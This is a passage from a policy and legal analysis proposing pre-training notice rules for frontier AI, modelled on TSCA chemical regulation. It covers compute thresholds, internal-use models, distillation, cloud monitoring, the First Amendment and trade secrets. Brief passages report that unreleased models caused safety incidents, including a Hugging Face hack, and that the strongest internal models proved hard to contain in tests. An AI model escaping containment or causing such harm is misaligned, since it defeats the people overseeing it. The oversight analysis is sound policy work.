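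That second gap may already matter for notice. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A newcomer could therefore complete one and stay far below the $1 billion spending threshold, even though a compute threshold would catch the run.

Regulating the company also leaves open when it should report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosures at regular intervals, plus an extra one when a developer makes a major decision that is likely to greatly increase its models' abilities. Starting a frontier run would often be such a decision, but the developer would have to judge the size of the gain before training, when it cannot know it. A reporting trigger based on compute would use a number that both the developer and the government can check.

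The two triggers can be combined, as the paper allows. A law could require every large developer to report on its security and internal controls, whatever models it trains, and require anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations to give notice of it. The FRONTIER Act already identifies large developers by both compute and spending, so Congress could amend it to require notice before training without designing a new system.

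## Where the comparison fails for software

Chemicals law makes assumptions that do not always hold for AI models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that let governments approve drugs one at a time: regulators can identify each drug and its maker, they know roughly what can go wrong and how to test for it, and companies find it hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. They think frontier AI fits these conditions poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its risks can spread. A duty to notify requires less than an approval system, since officials do not have to judge the product, but it faces several of the same problems.

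### Research before any sale

A company does not have to file a premanufacture notice (PMN) for a new chemical that it makes in small quantities solely for research, and the nanomaterial rule has a similar exemption. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the company does not have to apply for the exemption but must be able to prove that it qualifies. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn the researchers of any health risks it knows about.

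The exemption makes sense if research exposes few people to a substance, but it defines a "small" amount as no more than the research reasonably needs. EPA's *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986) gives examples of amounts that might qualify, ranging from a pound of a dye additive to 80,000 barrels (about 13 million litres) of shale oil from a pilot plant. A training run of 10^26 operations would pass the same test of reasonable need, because a developer cannot study a model of that size without training one. An AI law that copied this exemption could therefore excuse many of the runs it was meant to cover.

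Models can also cause harm during research. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face.

EPA faced a similar problem with genetically engineered microorganisms used in industry, such as bacteria that break down pollution, which TSCA covers. *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997) explains why the usual research exemption did not suit them. Unlike ordinary chemicals, microorganisms may multiply and spread beyond the test site, so a small quantity may not stay small.

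EPA therefore made the exemption depend on containment. Researchers who work inside a suitable closed structure do not have to notify the agency, though most must keep records of their precautions. For a field trial, they must apply at least 60 days ahead and cannot begin until EPA approves, even if the 60 days have passed. One commenter accused EPA of the "wholesale removal" of an exemption that Congress had granted. EPA replied that Congress had exempted only small quantities and had told the agency to define them.

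These rules are a better model for AI than the ordinary chemical exemption. A law could require notice of every training run above a compute threshold, whatever its purpose. It could then require less of a developer that keeps the new model on isolated computers.

However, containment should not fully exempt a developer from giving notice, because it is harder to verify for a model than for a microbe. For some low-risk microorganisms in commercial production, EPA requires treatment that kills at least 99.9999% of the organisms in liquid and solid waste, which a laboratory can check. AI has no equivalent measure, and Mills's sources said that the strongest internal models were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests.

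### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the most capable models may never trigger a duty to notify before release, because developers may keep them for internal use. Mills reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check how large the gap is between the unreleased and public models.

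In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company spokesperson later told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Chemicals law deals with internal use better than most AI bills do. The duty to file a PMN depends on manufacture for a commercial purpose, not on sale, so a company that makes a new catalyst solely for its own factory generally has to file. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a company also loses the research exemption if it uses any of the chemical for a commercial purpose other than research, with a few exceptions.

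Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of its normal research. Under a rule like the chemical one, the model would lose its research exemption as soon as it was used to write code for a product Anthropic sells. It would stay exempt only if all its uses counted as research, which would be hard to show at a company whose research and products are both software.

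One of the exceptions would be dangerous to copy for AI. After finishing its research, a company can turn leftover material into other chemicals for sale without filing a premanufacture notice (PMN) for the original substance. Under a similar exception, an AI developer could use an unreported research model to generate training data for a commercial one. Officials might receive a notice about the commercial model and never learn of the stronger research model.

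A notice before training avoids most of these difficulties, because it is due whether or not the developer plans to release the model. A second notice could be due when staff first use the model for anything other than testing. That date may be unclear, since some employees will try a new model on their own work while others are still testing it. A law could instead tie the second notice to an event that leaves a record, such as the model first getting permission to change the company's code.

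The EU's position on internal use is unsettled. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models a company places on the market. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act also covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how those duties would apply while a model is in use.

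### When a modified model counts as new

A chemical's molecular identity stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a model's abilities can change greatly after its first training run, sometimes without further training. Ansari describes how developers can improve a model by giving it tools and memory, or letting it do more computation for each task.

Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

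1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the true figure would be lower. But an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and discard the failures. The developer's original notice would describe the same model in both cases, although the model's practical abilities would be very different.

For size, EPA's test for a discrete form requires a deliberate change and a shift of more than seven standard deviations. A similar AI rule could require a developer to report again when it has deliberately changed a model and the model's test scores have moved by more than chance would explain.

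The seven-deviation margin would work badly for AI models, though, especially the most capable ones, which matter most. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so it would have to gain more than ten points before the developer had to report. A model that gets 96% right has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so it would have to gain more than 4.3 points. It could gain only four, so no improvement would trigger a report.

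EPA's rule for coatings has the opposite fault, because it applies to changes of any size. If each new software tool counted as a coating, developers would have to file constantly.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have used compute to decide when further training turned a covered model into a new one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the bill's final version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 or more operations costing over $10 million. A developer can calculate both figures in advance. But the test would not cover giving a model new tools or letting it make repeated attempts, since neither requires training.

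Significant new use rules (SNURs) fit this problem better because they apply to what people do with a substance rather than what it is. A SNUR usually takes its terms from a consent order, and an AI rule could take them from the developer's notice. The notice would state which tools the model will have, how much computation it can use on a task and whether outsiders can download it. The developer would have to notify officials again before going beyond those terms, so officials would not need to predict every dangerous use.

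This approach has to be limited to the developer's own major decisions, because customers keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. Publishing the weights or greatly increasing the computation allowed per task would be suitable triggers for notice. The law would also need rules for models that other companies modify. A significant new use rule covers anyone who plans the listed use, but officials may not know who has downloaded a public model.

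### Predicting what a model will be able to do

When EPA has no test data on a new chemical, it can look at similar ones, as it did for the carbon nanotube in the consent order that Denison described. AI developers can similarly forecast a model's general performance. As training compute rises, a model's average error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve. OpenAI used this pattern to forecast GPT-4's error from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

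Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. Suppose, for example, that breaking into a network takes 50 steps and that one mistake ends the attempt, though real attackers can often recover. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 61%. So steady improvement on individual steps can make a dangerous ability seem to appear suddenly, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how far a given amount of training will improve each step.

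Even a finished model can be hard to assess. In its August report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Drug regulators have an easier task, because the list of things that could go wrong with a drug is long but usually manageable. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, a common danger for which researchers have well-established measurements and statistics.

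EPA's predictions can also be very wrong, as Denison's example of aquatic toxicity showed. Poor forecasts weaken the case for deciding before training whether a model is safe. They weaken the case for notice less, because notice can still give officials time to arrange tests.

A notice could also make forecasts more useful if the developer estimated how likely the new model is to pass specified tests of dangerous abilities, then reported the results. After several runs, officials would know which companies' forecasts and which kinds of test deserved some trust. A developer might exaggerate the expected danger to avoid being caught underestimating it, so officials would have to count false alarms as well as missed dangers.

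### Copies

The production and exposure figures in a nanomaterial report are connected, because making more of a material usually means that more people handle it. For software, the connection largely disappears. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, copying it takes

(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds,

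or about 27 minutes. A developer that has trained one copy has in effect produced as many as it or a thief wants.

Production volume still has a counterpart in software, because each running copy of a model needs chips. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the computing power used to serve them indicates how widely people use it. The developer can also restrict access or switch the model off. A yearly report on use would therefore be informative for such a model, though it would not cover stolen copies.

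Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them and cannot recall the copies. Each copy keeps all of the original's abilities, whereas a spilled chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads. Safety training offers limited protection because users can train a downloaded model further. Ansari finds that this further training can remove controls built into the model, although controls on the platforms that host it may remain.

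How strictly to treat published weights is disputed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Researchers and start-ups reply that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they stand to gain commercially if rivals' open models face more scrutiny.

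A duty to notify could leave that argument unsettled and still require the developer to state before training whether it intends to publish the weights, report any change of plan, and give fresh notice before publishing. EPA's rules for microorganisms follow the same logic, requiring the most from researchers when an organism leaves containment. The notice should also cover security in detail, because theft of the weights can have the same result as publication.

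### Thresholds that lose their meaning

A nanometre will be the same length in 2040, but a given amount of training compute will probably produce a more capable model by then. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, based on language models released from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, the compute needed would fall tenfold in

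8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

A developer could then match a model that once took 10^26 operations to train with just over 10^25 after two years, and with less than 10^25 soon afterwards. This is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves every five to 14 months, roughly, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

Developers can lower the cost further through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model made by training an existing Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The new model solved 72.6% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation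 solved 47%.

The original Alibaba model had about 32.5 billion parameters and had trained on 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The extra training would have added less than 1% to that, even if each example averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them all three times. The finished model was therefore well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although it had learned from a much larger model. It was good at mathematics but did not necessarily match R1 at everything.

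Developers can also distil a competitor's model through its public service. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against its Claude models. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. Either way, a rule that counts only the computation used to train the final model would miss much of the computation behind a distilled model's abilities.

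Reinforcement learning, which Mills calls one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains in ability, causes a different problem. A law that counts every stage of training would cover a large reinforcement learning run, like Reflection's, but not a short run on well-chosen tasks that produced a similar gain.

Legislators have tried several ways to keep compute thresholds from going out of date. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this would have kept the law up to date as training became more efficient. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum cost of $100 million, which would have made the law narrower as computing became cheaper. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold,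 and it can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities even if its compute is below the threshold.

The Commission's second power is useful for finished models but less so for notice before training, when a model's abilities are still uncertain. For pre-training notice, a legislature could let an agency lower the compute threshold every year or two and keep the notice short for smaller runs. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so even a threshold of 10^24 would exclude small start-ups and most university laboratories.

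The drift is also less serious if the main aim is early warning. Developers of the most capable models still use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold would probably catch the first model with a new dangerous ability. It would be more likely to miss later models that reproduce the ability with less compute, but officials who had read the first notice would have had time to prepare for them.

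### Detecting a run at home and abroad

Chemical plants are hard to hide, and imported chemicals pass through ports. TSCA treats an importer much like a domestic manufacturer, so a company cannot avoid filing a premanufacture notice by making a new chemical overseas and shipping it to the United States. But officials who can see a factory may still not know the size of the particles it makes, and the small number of nanomaterial reports suggests that seeing the factory helps little when the legal test depends on what happens inside.

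Officials can find a large data centre from its construction and electricity use, but from outside they cannot easily tell whether it is training a model or doing work for customers. A developer would need about 96,000 H100 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, to perform 10^26 operations in 30 days. A cloud company would notice a customer renting that many chips, though it might not know what the customer was using them for.

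Ansari cites proposals to make cloud companies verify the identity of such customers and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks suit training better than everyday model use, because a training customer is usually large and identifiable and rents machines for a long time. Everyday use involves huge numbers of small requests, often generated by other software, and monitoring them would intrude much more on privacy.

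A developer could try to hide a training run by dividing it among several cloud companies. If it used ten, each would supply fewer than 10,000 chips and attract less attention. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient but might not prevent it. A reporting rule for cloud companies would therefore need a much lower threshold than the rule for developers, and an agency would need to be able to combine the cloud companies' reports.

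Borders are a bigger problem. American law can require an American company to report a model it trains abroad, because the duty can apply to the developer wherever its chips are. The United States could require a foreign company to give notice when it offers its model to American customers, as TSCA does for an imported chemical, but training would be over by then. If the company kept the model to itself, the American government might have no legal way to demand anything.

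Anyone can download a foreign model's published weights, so they can enter the country without an importer or a customs check. A law could treat the first American cloud company to offer such a model as its importer. That would produce reports on widely used foreign models, but individuals could still run smaller ones on their own machines without a report. Governments would need to share their notices or rely on intelligence agencies to get timely warning of a foreign training run.

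### Where AI is easier to notify

In some ways a duty to notify should work better for AI than it has for nanomaterials. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover at most 15 companies. An agency could call them all in a day, and it would notice if a leading developer filed nothing for a year.

The AI companies would also know that the law applied to them, because they have to calculate their compute anyway. The paperwork would be less of a burden for them than spending 107 hours on one report may be for a small chemical company.

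Long planning also helps because a developer that finds a problem can postpone the run. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. An official might request such a delay after reading a notice, but Anthropic made the change without being asked.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approving products one by one works best in industries with few companies, though they say nobody has proved it. The same is probably true of notification rules. Frontier AI will have few developers only as long as training needs so much money and hardware. Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four earlier technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. If dangerous AI requires substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, controls like those for nuclear technology may suit it.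 If it becomes widely accessible, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

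## Authority, speech and trade secrets

EPA wrote the nanomaterial reporting rule under section 8(a) of TSCA, which already let it demand reports, and other parts of the Act set fines for companies that do not comply. No American agency has an equivalent power over AI developers. A duty to report training runs also raises a question about free speech under the First Amendment that rarely comes up in chemicals law, because many AI models produce text.

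### Why an AI notice needs a statute

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, searched federal law for powers that could support a system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. They concluded that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation, but some existing powers could help with tracking. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry. Agencies can also attach reporting conditions to federal contracts, though these bind only companies that want the contracts. The most promising power was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden's order relied on, but critics dispute that it covers routine AI reports.

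Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to use an old law for a new purpose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, holding that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that this principle would apply to a system of government approval for AI models. A duty only to report is less vulnerable, because the paperwork would cost large developers little. But a court might base its decision on the importance of AI rather than on that cost.

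*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they can give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned and consistent over time. Commerce would struggle to show a consistent practice of collecting reports on AI. Before Biden's order, BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues.

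Section 8(a) of TSCA is in a stronger position because it covers reports that the EPA "may reasonably require". The Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress can use words such as "reasonable" to leave an agency room for judgement, so an AI statute could borrow TSCA's phrase.

Congress would still have to decide how much to leave to the agency. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule usually goes through up to 90 days of White House review of the draft, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 days of a second White House review. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. The nanomaterial rule took 21 months from proposal to publication. If Congress put the compute threshold, the deadline and the main contents of the notice in the statute, developers could start reporting without waiting for a rule,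 and the agency could adjust the threshold later.

### A factual report to an agency

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling reason and a law narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers most commercial speech, it needs a substantial reason and a law that directly serves it without going further than necessary. A more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to some factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

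A duty to report facts confidentially is the easiest kind to defend. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, noting that the Commission, not the public, was the audience for the report. A notice that gave officials a training run's planned compute, location and security measures would be similar.

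Courts have also accepted some requirements to file factual reports that officials then publish. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed a judgment for the industry group PhRMA. The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report information about certain medicines to the state. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) complained that the judges had applied only intermediate scrutiny and had treated the public's lack of information as reason enough for the law. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the decision to mean that reporting duties in the Ninth Circuit face strict scrutiny only if they require a political or ideological statement.

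A reporting rule can be unconstitutional even if it promises confidentiality, however. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), brought by the group that later opposed the BIS proposal, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors confidentially to the attorney general. The state had hardly used the reports to start investigations, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. Donors' right to associate in private does not extend to a company's data centre, so the decision does not directly threaten a rule requiring notice of training runs. But an agency that collected notices, left them unread and failed to protect them would be in a weak position if a developer sued.

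### Public statements about risk

Courts are more suspicious when a law requires a company to make predictions or judgments. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel treated these reports as factual commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar requirements.

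The panel applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties and found them probably unconstitutional. One would have made companies report emissions from suppliers, customers and others they do not control. The other, SB 261, would have made them publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. In the court's view, SB 261 forced companies to answer "a speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans.

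State AI laws require developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A model's intended uses and the tests a developer ran are facts about its own product. A summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment requires predictions about a subject on which experts and politicians disagree. California could reply that SB 53 covers dangers from the developer's own models, whereas SB 261 required companies to report how a worldwide problem might affect them. That difference is real, but the court's objection to compelled predictions could still apply.

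Requiring companies to give predictions to officials may raise First Amendment problems even if the predictions stay private. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the law kept the assessments confidential. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful speech. A forecast of a new model's score on a hacking test is more technical than those opinions, but requiring one carries more legal risk than requiring a company to state its planned compute.

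A legislature could therefore put the requirement to report forecasts in a separate clause and state that the duties to report facts survive if a court strikes that clause down. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to a lower court to decide whether the valid part can stand without the rest. WilmerHale warns that if it cannot, companies could avoid reporting even their own emissions.

The closest ruling on AI is *X.AI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including its sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the March decision, in which Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal considered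 the summaries commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation supports California in the case, expects the state to win but worries that even unsuccessful lawsuits could leave AI laws suspended for unpredictable periods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *x.AI LLC v. Bonta* argues that courts should apply a more relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The judges will normally have to follow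 the November climate ruling unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court changes it.

These cases concern information for investors and customers. A confidential notice of a training run would inform neither, so the government would have to defend it on other grounds, such as national security or preparing tests of the finished model. The government should be able to explain how officials will use each item in the notice. EPA's record with nanomaterial reports would be poor evidence for that explanation.

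### Waiting for permission

A law that bars training or release until officials approve is the hardest to defend. Courts are deeply suspicious of requirements to get permission before speaking, which they call prior restraints. New-chemical review does not face this objection because nobody argues that making a carbon nanotube is speech.

In the best-known software case, which began in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the licensing system was a prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The ruling did not cover object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The decision is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules.

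Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that nobody uses to express ideas to another person. A developer could answer that a language model exists to produce language, and that choosing its data and shaping its character resembles editing. It could also cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, to show that a government can burden speech by burdening the materials needed to produce it.

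The counter-argument is that training a model is conduct rather than speech. The developer runs chips for weeks or months, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applies whether the model will write essays or predict the shapes of proteins. The developer remains free to publish its code and research. Courts have often upheld restrictions based on what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. More recently, a judge ruled in August that the addictive design of social media feeds is not protected speech, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. EPIC, an advocacy group, had filed a brief in the case.

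The conduct argument is stronger for training than for release, because putting weights online looks more like publishing. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the test. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without making the government prove that an attack was imminent. The Court has never decided whether software is speech, so either side could win.

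Even if training or release counts as speech, a licensing system can be constitutional if it has enough safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that censored films. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from it and later decisions: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

New-chemical review would have trouble meeting the second requirement, because a company must wait for EPA's decision, however late. An AI law that copied this default would invite a challenge. TSCA's pre-2016 default, which let a company proceed if EPA missed its deadline, would be easier to defend.

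A notice followed by a fixed wait is safer still because officials cannot refuse permission, but it carries some risk. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down a Dearborn, Michigan, rule requiring 30 days' notice of marches. A court would have less reason to object to the same wait for a training run, because developers usually plan large runs months ahead, while protesters often need to respond quickly to events.

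### Confidential business information under TSCA

Section 14 of TSCA lets a company claim information in its filings as confidential business information (CBI). Before 2016 most companies did not have to justify a claim when they made it, and the protection had no fixed end. GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained something the company claimed as confidential.

The 2016 amendments require companies to substantiate many confidentiality claims when they file. A company must certify that it has protected the information, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover it by reverse engineering. Protection usually lasts ten years, and the company can apply to renew it. EPA must review most claims for a chemical's specific identity, and at least a quarter of other claims, within 90 days. Companies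 generally cannot keep health and safety studies confidential. An official who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to a year.

Companies don't have to substantiate confidentiality claims for several kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, specific uses and production volumes. These make up much of a nanomaterial report, so a company can keep large parts of it secret without explaining why.

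In the first three years under the new system, 5,069 cases had claims subject to review, according to EPA figures that the National Law Review published. (A case is a filing and any later amendments to it.) EPA had reached a final determination in 572 of these cases and accepted every reviewed claim in 523 of those, or 91%. Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 415 cases. The figures do not include reasons for the withdrawals, but some companies may have given up claims they could not justify.

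Another 2,002 cases were still under review. At the average rate, about 420 cases would have arrived in the last 90 days, so most of the 2,002 had probably been waiting longer than that. An AI agency would receive far fewer notices and could check every claim with a few people who understood the technology.

The reverse-engineering test would also suit AI. A developer could hardly claim that the existence of a huge data centre was secret when anyone can see it from the road or in satellite images. The developer would have a better case for keeping its training methods and data confidential, because those are harder to work out.

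### A file worth stealing

A notice of a training run could be valuable to a competitor before the run begins. A rival could use the amount of compute, the number of chips and the start date to estimate when training would finish, then hurry its own release or try to hire engineers before the launch. The model's size and amount of training data would reveal how the developer had divided its compute between the two, which might save the rival expensive experiments. Investors could also profit from the information in the notice.

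The notice's section on security would matter more to a foreign intelligence service. It would describe where the weights will be, which chips and software will hold them, and how the developer plans to protect them. A spy could learn some of this by breaking into one company, but the agency's files would cover every leading developer. Even if each notice contained little that was secret, the notices together could reveal which company was ahead and which was easiest to steal from.

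Government systems are not secure by default. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account. A year later, her department proposed that companies email their quarterly notices of training runs to BIS.

Current AI laws offer some protection for trade secrets, though none was written for a file of planned training runs. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can. It also exempts the summaries of internal-use risk from public-records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff who need them. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, request only strictly necessary data and have adequate cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem because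 its registration statements would contain no technical plans. The Senate bills on government testing create a larger risk because officials could have access to the model itself.

The simplest way to protect the information in notices is to collect less of it. Officials need the planned compute and start date to prepare for a model, but they could inspect detailed security plans at the company and keep only a record of the visit. The agency could store the information it does collect on an isolated system that logs who opens each file. Most training plans also don't need to stay secret for ten years. The law could let the agency publish the compute figure some months after the model's release unless the developer gave a good reason to withhold it.

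### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution also bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given EPA research data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The result depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Using or disclosing later data was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and had accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. The Court also held that a company with a valid claim should seek compensation afterwards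 and could not block the disclosure in advance.

An AI notice law should therefore specify from the start who will see each item and when the agency may publish it. Even then, some claims may survive, because a developer that only has to give notice gets no licence in return and could argue that, unlike Monsanto, it never agreed to an exchange.

Recent challenges have not succeeded so far. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's claim that Oregon's power to publish trade secrets in the public interest, which the state had not yet used, was a taking on its face. In its lawsuit against California, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law and criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI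 Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A developer would have a stronger claim if the government had promised to keep a particular secret and then published it.
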